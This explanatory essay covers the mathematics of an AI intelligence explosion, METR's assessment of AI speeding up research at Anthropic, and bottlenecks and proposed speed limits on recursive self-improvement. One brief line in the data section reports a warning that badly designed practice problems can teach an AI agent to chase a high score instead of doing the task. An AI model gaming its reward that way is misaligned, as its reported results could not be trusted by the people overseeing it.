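In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, all growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity. Ord shows that this is a consequence of the equation people chose. More generally, capability might grow at any rate f(A) that depends on its present level. A small gain dA then takes a time dA/f(A), and the time needed to reach infinity is the sum of all these small times:

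t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

For A^1.2, starting at 1, the sum is 5, as in the table. For A log A, where log is the natural logarithm, the gain per year rises more than proportionally with A, so growth is faster than exponential. But the sum has no limit, so capability never becomes infinite. It grows doubly exponentially, meaning its logarithm grows exponentially.

Whether growth is singular is a surprisingly poor guide to how dramatic it is. Moravec's 2003 paper gives a close relative of this curve that starts at 1 with the same initial growth rate as the columns of the table. It reaches about 600 after two years and about 10⁶⁴ after five. The curve with r = 1.2 reaches infinity at the end of the fifth year, but it stays below the doubly exponential curve until the last thousandth of a second.

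Ord thinks A log A could describe AI research if A is the number of AI researchers and each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number, for instance because each learns a little from the others' work. Kurzweil also preferred this form because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. However, such cases are rare among equations of this continuous kind. Small amounts of duplicated effort, or ideas that get slightly harder to find, would push growth back to exponential or below.

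Rising growth rates are therefore not a sign that a quantity will become infinite in a finite time. If some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow faster than exponentially but would still be finite at every date.

### The time needed to go around the loop

A differential equation assumes that each improvement starts to help immediately. In practice, someone has to train the next model or build the next chip before it can contribute to research. When Ord modelled improvement in separate steps, singular growth became much harder to get.

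Suppose that each trip around the loop takes exactly a year and adds A² to capability. Starting from 1, the continuous equation with r = 2 would reach infinity after one year, while the stepwise version would go to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five years. After any number of years, the loop has run only a finite number of times, and each run has added a finite amount. A loop therefore can't produce singular growth if its duration is fixed or can't shrink below some minimum, however large the improvements are.

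Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion for continuous growth in which progress depends on capability a fixed time earlier. Any such delay, however short, prevents capability from reaching infinity in their model. Growth is instead roughly doubly exponential, at a rate inversely proportional to the delay.

Singular growth thus requires the generation time, the time needed to go once around the loop, to shrink towards zero. Ord's theorem gives the exact conditions. Write T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on for the successive generation times. Capability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if:

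- the generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many trips fit into a finite period;
- the gains in capability add up without limit.

Generation times of 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on meet the first condition because their sum never exceeds four years. Times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ years and so on also shrink towards zero, but they fail the condition because their sum eventually exceeds any number. Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other.

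Two of Ord's examples show that a society could have far more to fear from growth that is not singular than from growth that is. The figures here assume a starting capability of 1 and a first trip of one year. In the first example, the generation times are 1/n years (1, ½, ⅓ and so on), and each trip multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. Capability is a number with 620 digits after little more than two years, but the growth is not singular, because capability never becomes infinite in a finite time. In the second, the generation times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the nth trip adds only 1/n to capability. This growth is singular, with capability reaching infinity after about a hundred years, but halfway through that time it is only about 70.

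Doubling time can mislead here because it combines the length of a loop with the size of its effect. If each trip around the loop takes a year but improves capability by ever larger factors, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays at a year, so capability still cannot become infinite in a finite time. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

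He thinks it very unlikely that these times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops in AI research already take only seconds, as when an AI system rewrites the software that organizes its own work. But they improve a tiny part of the whole, and would probably soon run out of gains if the underlying model stayed the same. Designing a better way to train that model takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. (The loops that run through people or emulations have generation times of their own.)

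### Where the equations stop working

Ord knows of nobody in his field who believes that capability will actually become infinite. Solomonoff had already remarked that infinities in science usually mean the equations break down near the infinite point. He still thought it very likely that the scientific community, human and artificial, could grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years before that point.

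A minimum generation time would be enough to keep capability from becoming infinite. Suppose, in the r = 1.2 example, that the growth rate cannot exceed five times its starting value. The equation would describe the first four years correctly but fail completely in the fifth, because the growth rate would have reached its limit and capability would grow only exponentially from then on. By the end of year four, though, capability would already have risen 3,125-fold, and progress that used to take a year would take about ten weeks.

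If an explosion happens, Ord expects it to go roughly as follows. Growth would begin at the exponential pace of human research. As AI took over more of the work, generation times would fall and the growth rate would climb. Once generation times reached their minimum, growth would settle into a much faster exponential, then level off as capability neared a ceiling. That ceiling could be far below perfect intelligence, since a shortage of training data, the limits of silicon chips or some flaw in the AI that started the process could end it much earlier.

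Human population growth is a real example of such a failure. The 1960 model that Thorstad mentions, by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, fitted a curve with r = 2 to two thousand years of population figures. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. In October 2026, Li and colleagues observed that the population was still finite. The curve was a reasonable choice. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the last million years population had grown at a rate roughly proportional to its size, which is what r = 2 means, although this relation stopped holding near the end of that period.

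Chance also makes the date harder to forecast. Li and colleagues modeled improvements as arriving at random moments instead of continuously. The conditions for reaching infinity stayed the same, but the single date became a range of possible dates. Even an observer who knew every parameter of the model would have the same percentage uncertainty about the time left as at the start.

### Efficiency is not intelligence

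In the model that gave r = 1 + λ − β, A is the efficiency of AI researchers who are already as good as people. As A rises, the same computers can run more of these researchers, but the researchers do not become any cleverer. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that was more productive. But he says nobody using this approach has yet modelled an explosion of intelligence itself. Cunningham and colleagues add that efficiency could keep accelerating while capabilities did not, for example if capabilities had a hard ceiling.

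Intelligence has no agreed scale, but this matters less for judging whether its growth is singular than for judging whether it is faster than exponential. If a measure goes to infinity at some date, so does its logarithm, so growth is singular on both scales or on neither. However, growth that is faster than exponential in the measure may not be in its logarithm.

Some scales can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. Suppose engineers measure an AI system by how long it works, on average, before making a mistake. If it stops making mistakes, that time becomes infinite, but the percentage of correct answers has only risen to 100%. Ord gives the same warning about the "time horizon", a popular measure from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take people.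 An infinite time horizon would mean that the system never failed at the kinds of computer work in the test. It might still be worse than people at learning from experience, or at solving kinds of problems the test leaves out.

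## How much AI is speeding up AI research

Outsiders have trouble measuring the feedback loop at an AI company because most of the relevant data are trade secrets. The best evidence so far comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data for eleven weeks in 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that using AI in research probably explained most of the change.

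### METR's study of Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November, after working with the company from 12 August to 29 October. Its staff saw evidence including test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, code volumes and spending on AI agents, according to METR's list, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

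The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined test score that Cunningham and colleagues also use. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

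METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though that estimate is very uncertain. Taken literally, it means that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, and would have been about 1.2 times as fast without the extra help from AI. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

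People still ran the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up their work mainly by assisting them. METR found no fully autonomous contributions of the most important kind, but it saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

The result depends partly on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, called Models 2, 3 and 4 in the study, which finished training between July and October 2026. An earlier estimate, in Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Mowshowitz thinks someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, without a lasting change of pace.

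Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR was free to publish its conclusions, but it acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. It adds that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine the redacted evidence. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, although AI companies let it use their models for free.

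One reason to take the finding seriously is that METR had reasoned that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because improvements get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute. Most of the project's staff came to believe in the doubling after seeing the internal data, though some disagreement remained.

### What the index and the time horizon measure

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts tests of different difficulty on one scale, so researchers can compare models that took different tests. In data from Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, a model's score rises by about 4.5 points with each doubling of training compute, and by about 15 points with a tenfold increase.

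But even with the index, intelligence has no agreed scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that a higher score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but poor evidence of how much better. If points near the top of the index represented smaller gains than points lower down, steady progress would look like acceleration. METR's figure of 1.9 therefore describes scores and is only an estimate of anything broader.

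The other common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated it by timing people with the relevant expertise on a set of tasks and then giving the same tasks to AI systems. The unit is easy to understand, but a system with a 12-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks that take those people 12 hours, and it may finish the others in minutes.

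Writers sometimes convert a model's index score into a time horizon. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* starts from a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and converts Mythos Preview's higher index score into 2.86 doublings, which gives 87 hours, or more than two working weeks. This estimate comes from assuming that the old relation between the two measures still held, not from testing the model on tasks of that length.

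Progress can also accelerate for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI compared four measures of capability from 2023 onward and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them, including the index and the time horizon. The data fit best when Epoch separated reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, from other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. A new training method invented by people could produce such a change by itself, so METR's attempt to separate AI's contribution from other causes matters as much as the 1.9 figure.

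### Why staff estimates count for little

Anthropic's employees gave far larger figures than METR did. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into them.

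It also points out that a gain for one person differs from a gain for the company. Suppose AI makes half of a researcher's work twelve times as fast but doesn't speed up the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish. The whole job then takes 54% as long, so the researcher gets only about 1.85 times as much done. A person who thinks mainly of the faster half could honestly report a twelvefold gain.

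People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, sixteen experienced programmers worked through 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with it.

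The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence of how AI affects developers' speed in 2026. In February 2026 METR reported on a later trial with newer tools, in which developers from the first study took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less. Neither result was precise enough to rule out no effect. The trial probably understates the benefit, because some developers refused to do tasks without AI, and they may be the ones it helps most. Such refusals will also make future trials harder to run.

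Surveys outside Anthropic give lower figures. In a survey of technical workers that METR published in May 2026, the typical respondent said AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording, and three times as fast. The gain in speed was larger because people also use AI for jobs that would not otherwise have been worth doing. METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial.

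Anthropic has relied on staff surveys before. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company's survey provided little evidence about overall risk. It criticized the small sample, the coarse questions and how Anthropic framed them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised similar doubts about a later survey and asked the company to reveal the exact question and how long staff spent answering it.

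The trend in these answers may be more informative than their level. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic researchers reported a median twofold gain from Opus 4.6 in February and an average fourfold gain from Mythos Preview soon afterwards. By October the answer was twelvefold. If employees exaggerated by the same factor each time, the gain still grew about sixfold in eight months. But Anthropic did not ask the same people the same question each time, and enthusiasm for a new model may inflate the answers.

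### Anthropic's figures on code

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer.

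The company calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, still calculated from it that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers under every economic model he tried (Kwa, 2026). He assumed that a line of code in 2026 is as good and as concise as one written before 2025. That is a strong assumption, because there is little pressure to keep code short when it takes almost no effort to produce. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

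Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. In a recurring test, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This task has an instant and unambiguous measure of success, and the gain does not mean that Anthropic trains its models 52 times as fast. Nobody outside the company had audited the figures, which it released days after filing to sell shares to the public.

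AI's ability to choose what to try next is harder to test. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions by Claude and by human researchers. Claude models from 2025 made the better decision half the time, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. If AI lacks judgement, as many researchers suspect, the gap was closing, at least for decisions of this kind.

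Anthropic's estimates of its overall speed were much lower than its staff's. In August 2026, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). By about late September, it estimated that its models' progress had sped up by a factor of 1.5 or more. Research speed and model progress are different quantities, since faster research need not produce equally fast gains in capability, but both estimates are far below twelvefold.

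### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A company's progress might settle at a faster pace, or it might become a self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues tried to determine which was likelier by multiplying three quantities:

- the return to research, which is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort;
- the gain in effective research effort from each extra point on the capabilities index;
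- the number of index points that come from a given gain in efficiency.

If the product is above 1, the loop sustains itself. With the return to research set at 1 and the third quantity at 6.5 on a logarithmic scale, the second quantity must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15% per index point.

If a laboratory doubles its algorithmic efficiency, its models gain about 4.5 index points. The loop sustains itself if that gain doubles research productivity, because the next doubling of efficiency then takes no longer than the last.

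To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues started with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. They assumed the gain from AI was zero at that time because studies had not clearly shown any benefit. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff had by then reported a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

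Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold gain in October, but that does not mean the loop has reached the threshold. The newest internal models probably score well above Opus 4.8, so the gain is spread over more points. Cunningham and colleagues considered even the fourfold figure very likely too high, and they warn that a gain in human tasks overstates the gain in research, which also needs computing power. But the 9% figure is an average since early 2025, and the latest points may have added much more than the first ones.

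The other inputs are also rough. Cunningham and colleagues got a return of 1 by assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. The first number comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Estimates that cover the whole process of making a model are higher, and they change the threshold a good deal:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
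|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The table still assumes that research effort triples every year. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, which one 2026 estimate supports, the rough figure of 9% would already be above the threshold.

Research effort may also have grown faster than assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this out because they did not know how much companies spend on each input and thought the share was probably still small. They also assumed that better algorithms and more compute raise the index equally, but there is evidence that many algorithmic improvements work best in very large models. The 6.5 may therefore be wrong for efficiency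 gains made without extra compute.

METR's later finding does not reverse the result, although it makes a very weak loop less likely. Call the product of the three quantities s, and suppose that people and chips keep increasing at their old pace. Each unit of progress then causes s further units, which cause s² more, and so on. If s is below 1, the pace eventually settles at

1 + s + s² + … = 1/(1 − s)

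times what it would have been without the loop. A strength of 0.5 is enough to double the pace. The figures of 9% and 15% give a strength of 0.6, which would eventually make progress 2.5 times as fast. So METR found roughly the acceleration that one would expect from a loop too weak to sustain itself.

An explosion would also produce a doubling early on, since a loop with a strength above 1 would double the pace before speeding it up much further. The formula applies only once the pace has settled, and METR saw signs that some growth rates were still rising. The outside inputs were not fixed either, since training compute kept growing, though its growth did not speed up.

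The finding also weakens one step of the calibration, which estimates the return to research by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort. This works only while progress is steady. If progress at Anthropic has doubled in a year, the old ratio may no longer be a good estimate.

### The case for a much weaker loop

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, argued in September and November 2026 that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, which is a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 on the scale above. At that strength, each index point would raise research productivity by only 1.5% to 3%, and the loop would eventually speed up progress by 11% to 25%. He also argued that benchmarks overstate how well AI does real research.

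Those numbers are hard to reconcile with METR's central estimate, in which AI adds about 70% to the old pace, but are much closer to the bottom of its range. If progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the difference, AI would have added 24%. The disagreement is therefore largely about how far to trust the index, and METR shares some of Naam's doubts. It says it may have overestimated the acceleration partly because the index mostly covers tasks that a computer can grade. It also thinks Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

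There is direct evidence that AI's research ability is uneven. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to optimize something, but have low success rates on complex debugging problems. A laboratory needs both skills. METR's "expenditure horizon", a newer measure that compares the costs of AI agents and people, also does not settle how much AI is speeding up AI research. The Decoder points out that it tests AI working alone, while most of the gain at Anthropic has come from people and AI working together.

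METR thinks it may also have underestimated the acceleration, because the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world usefulness. Further automation could also speed up research again. METR's interviews and surveys at Anthropic were also consistent with a doubling, though they have the usual weaknesses of self-reports. METR saw no bottleneck likely to halt progress within 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times during the study. On balance, its evidence suggests that Naam's figures are too low for Anthropic in late 2026, unless the scores are seriously misleading. It is much weaker evidence that the loop has passed the threshold.

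Better data could narrow the dispute, and Anthropic has much of it. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances AI produces. METR saw at least some of this information, but the public did not. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by arguing that an exact account of what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would, within weeks, publish its own analysis of its pace.

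## What could stop or slow the AI feedback loop

METR saw no bottleneck likely to halt progress at Anthropic within a year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Outsiders have to judge from public evidence whether the feedback loop will run short of computers, data or people who know what to try next. Companies and governments could also deliberately slow the loop.

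### Experiments on a fixed cluster

Suppose an AI company replaces 1,000 human researchers with a million equally skilled AI researchers but keeps the same computers for experiments. If the computers can run 1,000 experiments a day, each human could have run one a day, while each AI researcher would wait almost three years for a turn. If every idea needs its own experiment, the extra researchers add nothing, and economists would call researchers and computers perfect complements. But a million researchers might choose better ideas to test, design smaller tests or learn more from old results. Researchers and computers are substitutes to the extent that thinking can replace experiments.

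Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of computers to researchers when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computers. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. In a standard formula that gives both inputs equal weight at the start, extra researchers multiply total research effort by these amounts:

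| σ | 1,000 times as many researchers | 1,000,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 266 | about 250,000 |

When σ is below 1, effort has a ceiling however many researchers there are, and its height depends on the weights. With σ at 0.5, giving computers a weight of one tenth would raise the ceiling from twofold to tenfold. Complements would therefore rule out endless acceleration, but they might still allow progress to run several times faster for a while.

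Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, added computers to Jones's model of research and asked when AI researchers would produce explosive growth with all computing power held fixed. In the notation used earlier, where λ allows for duplicated effort and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, the conditions are:

- if σ is above 1, λ must exceed β, as before;
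- if σ is exactly 1, λ times the weight of labour must exceed β;
- if σ is below 1, β must be negative, so ideas would have to get easier to find.

In the earlier example, where λ = 0.4 and β = 0.2, the growth exponent approaches 1.2 if σ is above 1. If σ is 1 and the weights are equal, the exponent is exactly 1, so growth is only exponential. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible because it would let even a fixed human staff produce an explosion.

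The estimate of σ uses data on staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. There are 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives a σ of 2.58, which would make staff and computing power strong substitutes.

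But AI models were growing too, so experiments close to the size of the best model became more expensive, even relative to wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean perfect complements.

The data are not good enough to show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption means that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate uses better data, but if its model were correct, accounting for the size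 of training runs should not have changed the answer. Whitfill and Wu both later worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which still describes the findings as inconclusive.

The main uncertainty is whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and that more research could improve the methods. If AI researchers kept improving these methods, they could learn more and more from the same computing cluster. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could test this directly by giving teams random amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computers or both.

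### Chips, power and training runs

Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate from the first half of 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity was growing about 3.3-fold a year, or doubling every seven months. They also cite an older estimate that the compute used to train notable models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Training runs cannot keep growing faster than the supply of chips, because they would need an ever larger share of the chips.

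Chan and colleagues point out that hardware improvements typically take years of manufacturing and construction. New data centres also need electricity, capital and local consent. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

These delays would slow a feedback loop that depends on new hardware, but a software loop can use existing chips. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI reached expert level in AI research at today's running costs, a single leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

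Recent progress has also depended less on larger training runs than outsiders assumed. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said on 4 December 2026 that much of the recent gain in capabilities came from better algorithms, not only more compute, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* from IT之家. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed the same day that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

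McCandlish still called compute an important foundation of AI research and development. That can be true even if training runs are modest, as long as most of the compute goes to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. A chip shortage would then slow the loop mainly by limiting experiments, which makes the unknown value of σ more important.

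Better algorithms may also be of little use without larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. If training compute is 100, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising efficiency above 100 adds nothing unless training compute also increases.

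Evidence suggests that many past improvements work best in very large models. This may be partly because researchers expected training runs to keep growing, so they had good reason to develop algorithms that suited larger runs. If compute stopped growing, they might look for different algorithms.

### Data

Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data, which models train on first, will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. People may also struggle to provide useful training examples for systems that outperform them.

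In mathematics and coding, developers have partly solved the shortage of human data by training models on their own successful attempts. The method suits much of AI research, because an AI agent can change a training program, run it and measure the result. It suits biology less well, where results often come from slow, noisy and expensive experiments. A shortage of human data might therefore hold back AI in other fields without slowing the feedback loop much.

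Researchers disagree about how much past progress depended on data. Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress came from improvements in data, including better filtering of text and new material for later training. A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues instead found that most new algorithms helped models get more out of the data they had, which would make data less likely to run short. Cunningham and colleagues think that better filtering gives only a one-time boost, but that the supply of practice problems could keep growing because AI can help design them. According to IT之家, Kaplan warns that badly designed problems can teach an AI agent to chase a high score instead of doing the task.

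### Work that still needs people

According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If AI did that 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would go only 35% faster.

Part of the remaining work is deciding which research to pursue, and the evidence on whether AI can do this is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones, and another in which AI was weak at both choosing what to do and doing it. Chan and colleagues report that AI sometimes predicts better than people which ideas will work. They also note that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, though these may take the researchers hours or days.

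If people always had to do a tenth of the work, research could never go more than ten times as fast, as in Thorstad's example. But in the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), each advance makes AI researchers more efficient and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If that share fell from a tenth to a hundredth, the limit would rise from ten times as fast to a hundred times. Human judgement would then slow the loop for a time without stopping it. How long that lasts depends on how fast the share shrinks, and Chan and colleagues say there is no empirical data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

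### Growth spurts

Uneven automation could also let a loop sustain itself for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues imagine that making a model requires two processes, with efficiencies A₁ and A₂, and that AI can improve only process 2. The computing costs of the two processes add up. Since cost is the inverse of efficiency, overall efficiency, A, is given by:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose that each process costs 50 units of compute at the start:

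| Efficiency of process 2 | Total cost | Overall efficiency | Overall gain from a further 1% in process 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100 | 1 | 0.50% |
| 2 times | 75 | 1.33 | 0.33% |
| 10 times | 55 | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| 100 times | 50.5 | 1.98 | 0.01% |

Even a perfect process 2 would only double overall efficiency. The last column shows the elasticity of overall efficiency with respect to process 2. This elasticity is one of the links in the feedback loop, so the loop through process 2 weakens as the elasticity falls towards zero. A company might see its progress accelerate for months and conclude that an explosion had begun, when AI had only used up the gains in the part it was good at.

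Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest boosts where results are easy to check, such as making finished models run faster, and smaller ones in designing new architectures. The 52-fold speed-up in Anthropic's test on training code was one of these easily checked gains.

Some processes also have a low ceiling. If the code that controls a chip's calculations is already 50% efficient, perfect code would be only twice as efficient. Other ceilings must be much higher, because algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. A stall would also end if AI learned to improve process 1, which could start another spurt.

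### Training time and deliberate delays

Training a leading model takes three months or more, which in practice limits how quickly each generation of AI can help build the next. Developers can partly avoid the wait by improving the same model repeatedly after its initial training, or by making training more efficient. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

Some AI companies now want to add their own delays. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Its sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan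 to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that he recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait, and separately postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027.

A fixed wait matters more as the rest of the loop gets faster. Suppose that one generation of research and training takes 90 days, that each later generation takes half as long as the last, and that every generation begins with the wait:

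| Wait | Time for six generations | Length of the sixth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 177 days | 3 days |
| 14 days | 261 days | 17 days |
| 60 days | 537 days | 63 days |
| 90 days | 717 days | 93 days |

Even a 14-day wait would rule out singular growth, though not growth that is faster than exponential. The table overstates the delay, since people and older models could keep working during the wait. A rule would also have to specify whether further training turns an existing model into a new one.

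Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls Anthropic's 14-day promise inadequate. If a runaway loop needed only six more generations of Claude, as he supposes it might, Anthropic's waits would delay it by at most 84 days.

Other proposals would restrict the inputs to research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a company cuts the share of its compute used for capabilities research from 66% to 20% and uses much of the rest to serve customers. AI systems that do research and the experiments they run both need compute, so such a cut would slow research whether or not more of these systems could make up for fewer experiments.

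Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its initial training. Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this leaves out at least half of what matters, because later training also makes models more capable. Kaplan's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which IT之家 reproduces, support the objection. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but also scored lower on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index (137 against 149), so a limit on loss alone would have stopped the weaker model first.

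How long a country could keep up a slowdown depends partly on its rivals. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts that lead at six to seven months in December 2026, but estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not learn from American models and methods. Because Chinese companies would have less to copy if American companies slowed down, ChinaTalk expects restrictions on compute or automated research to shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

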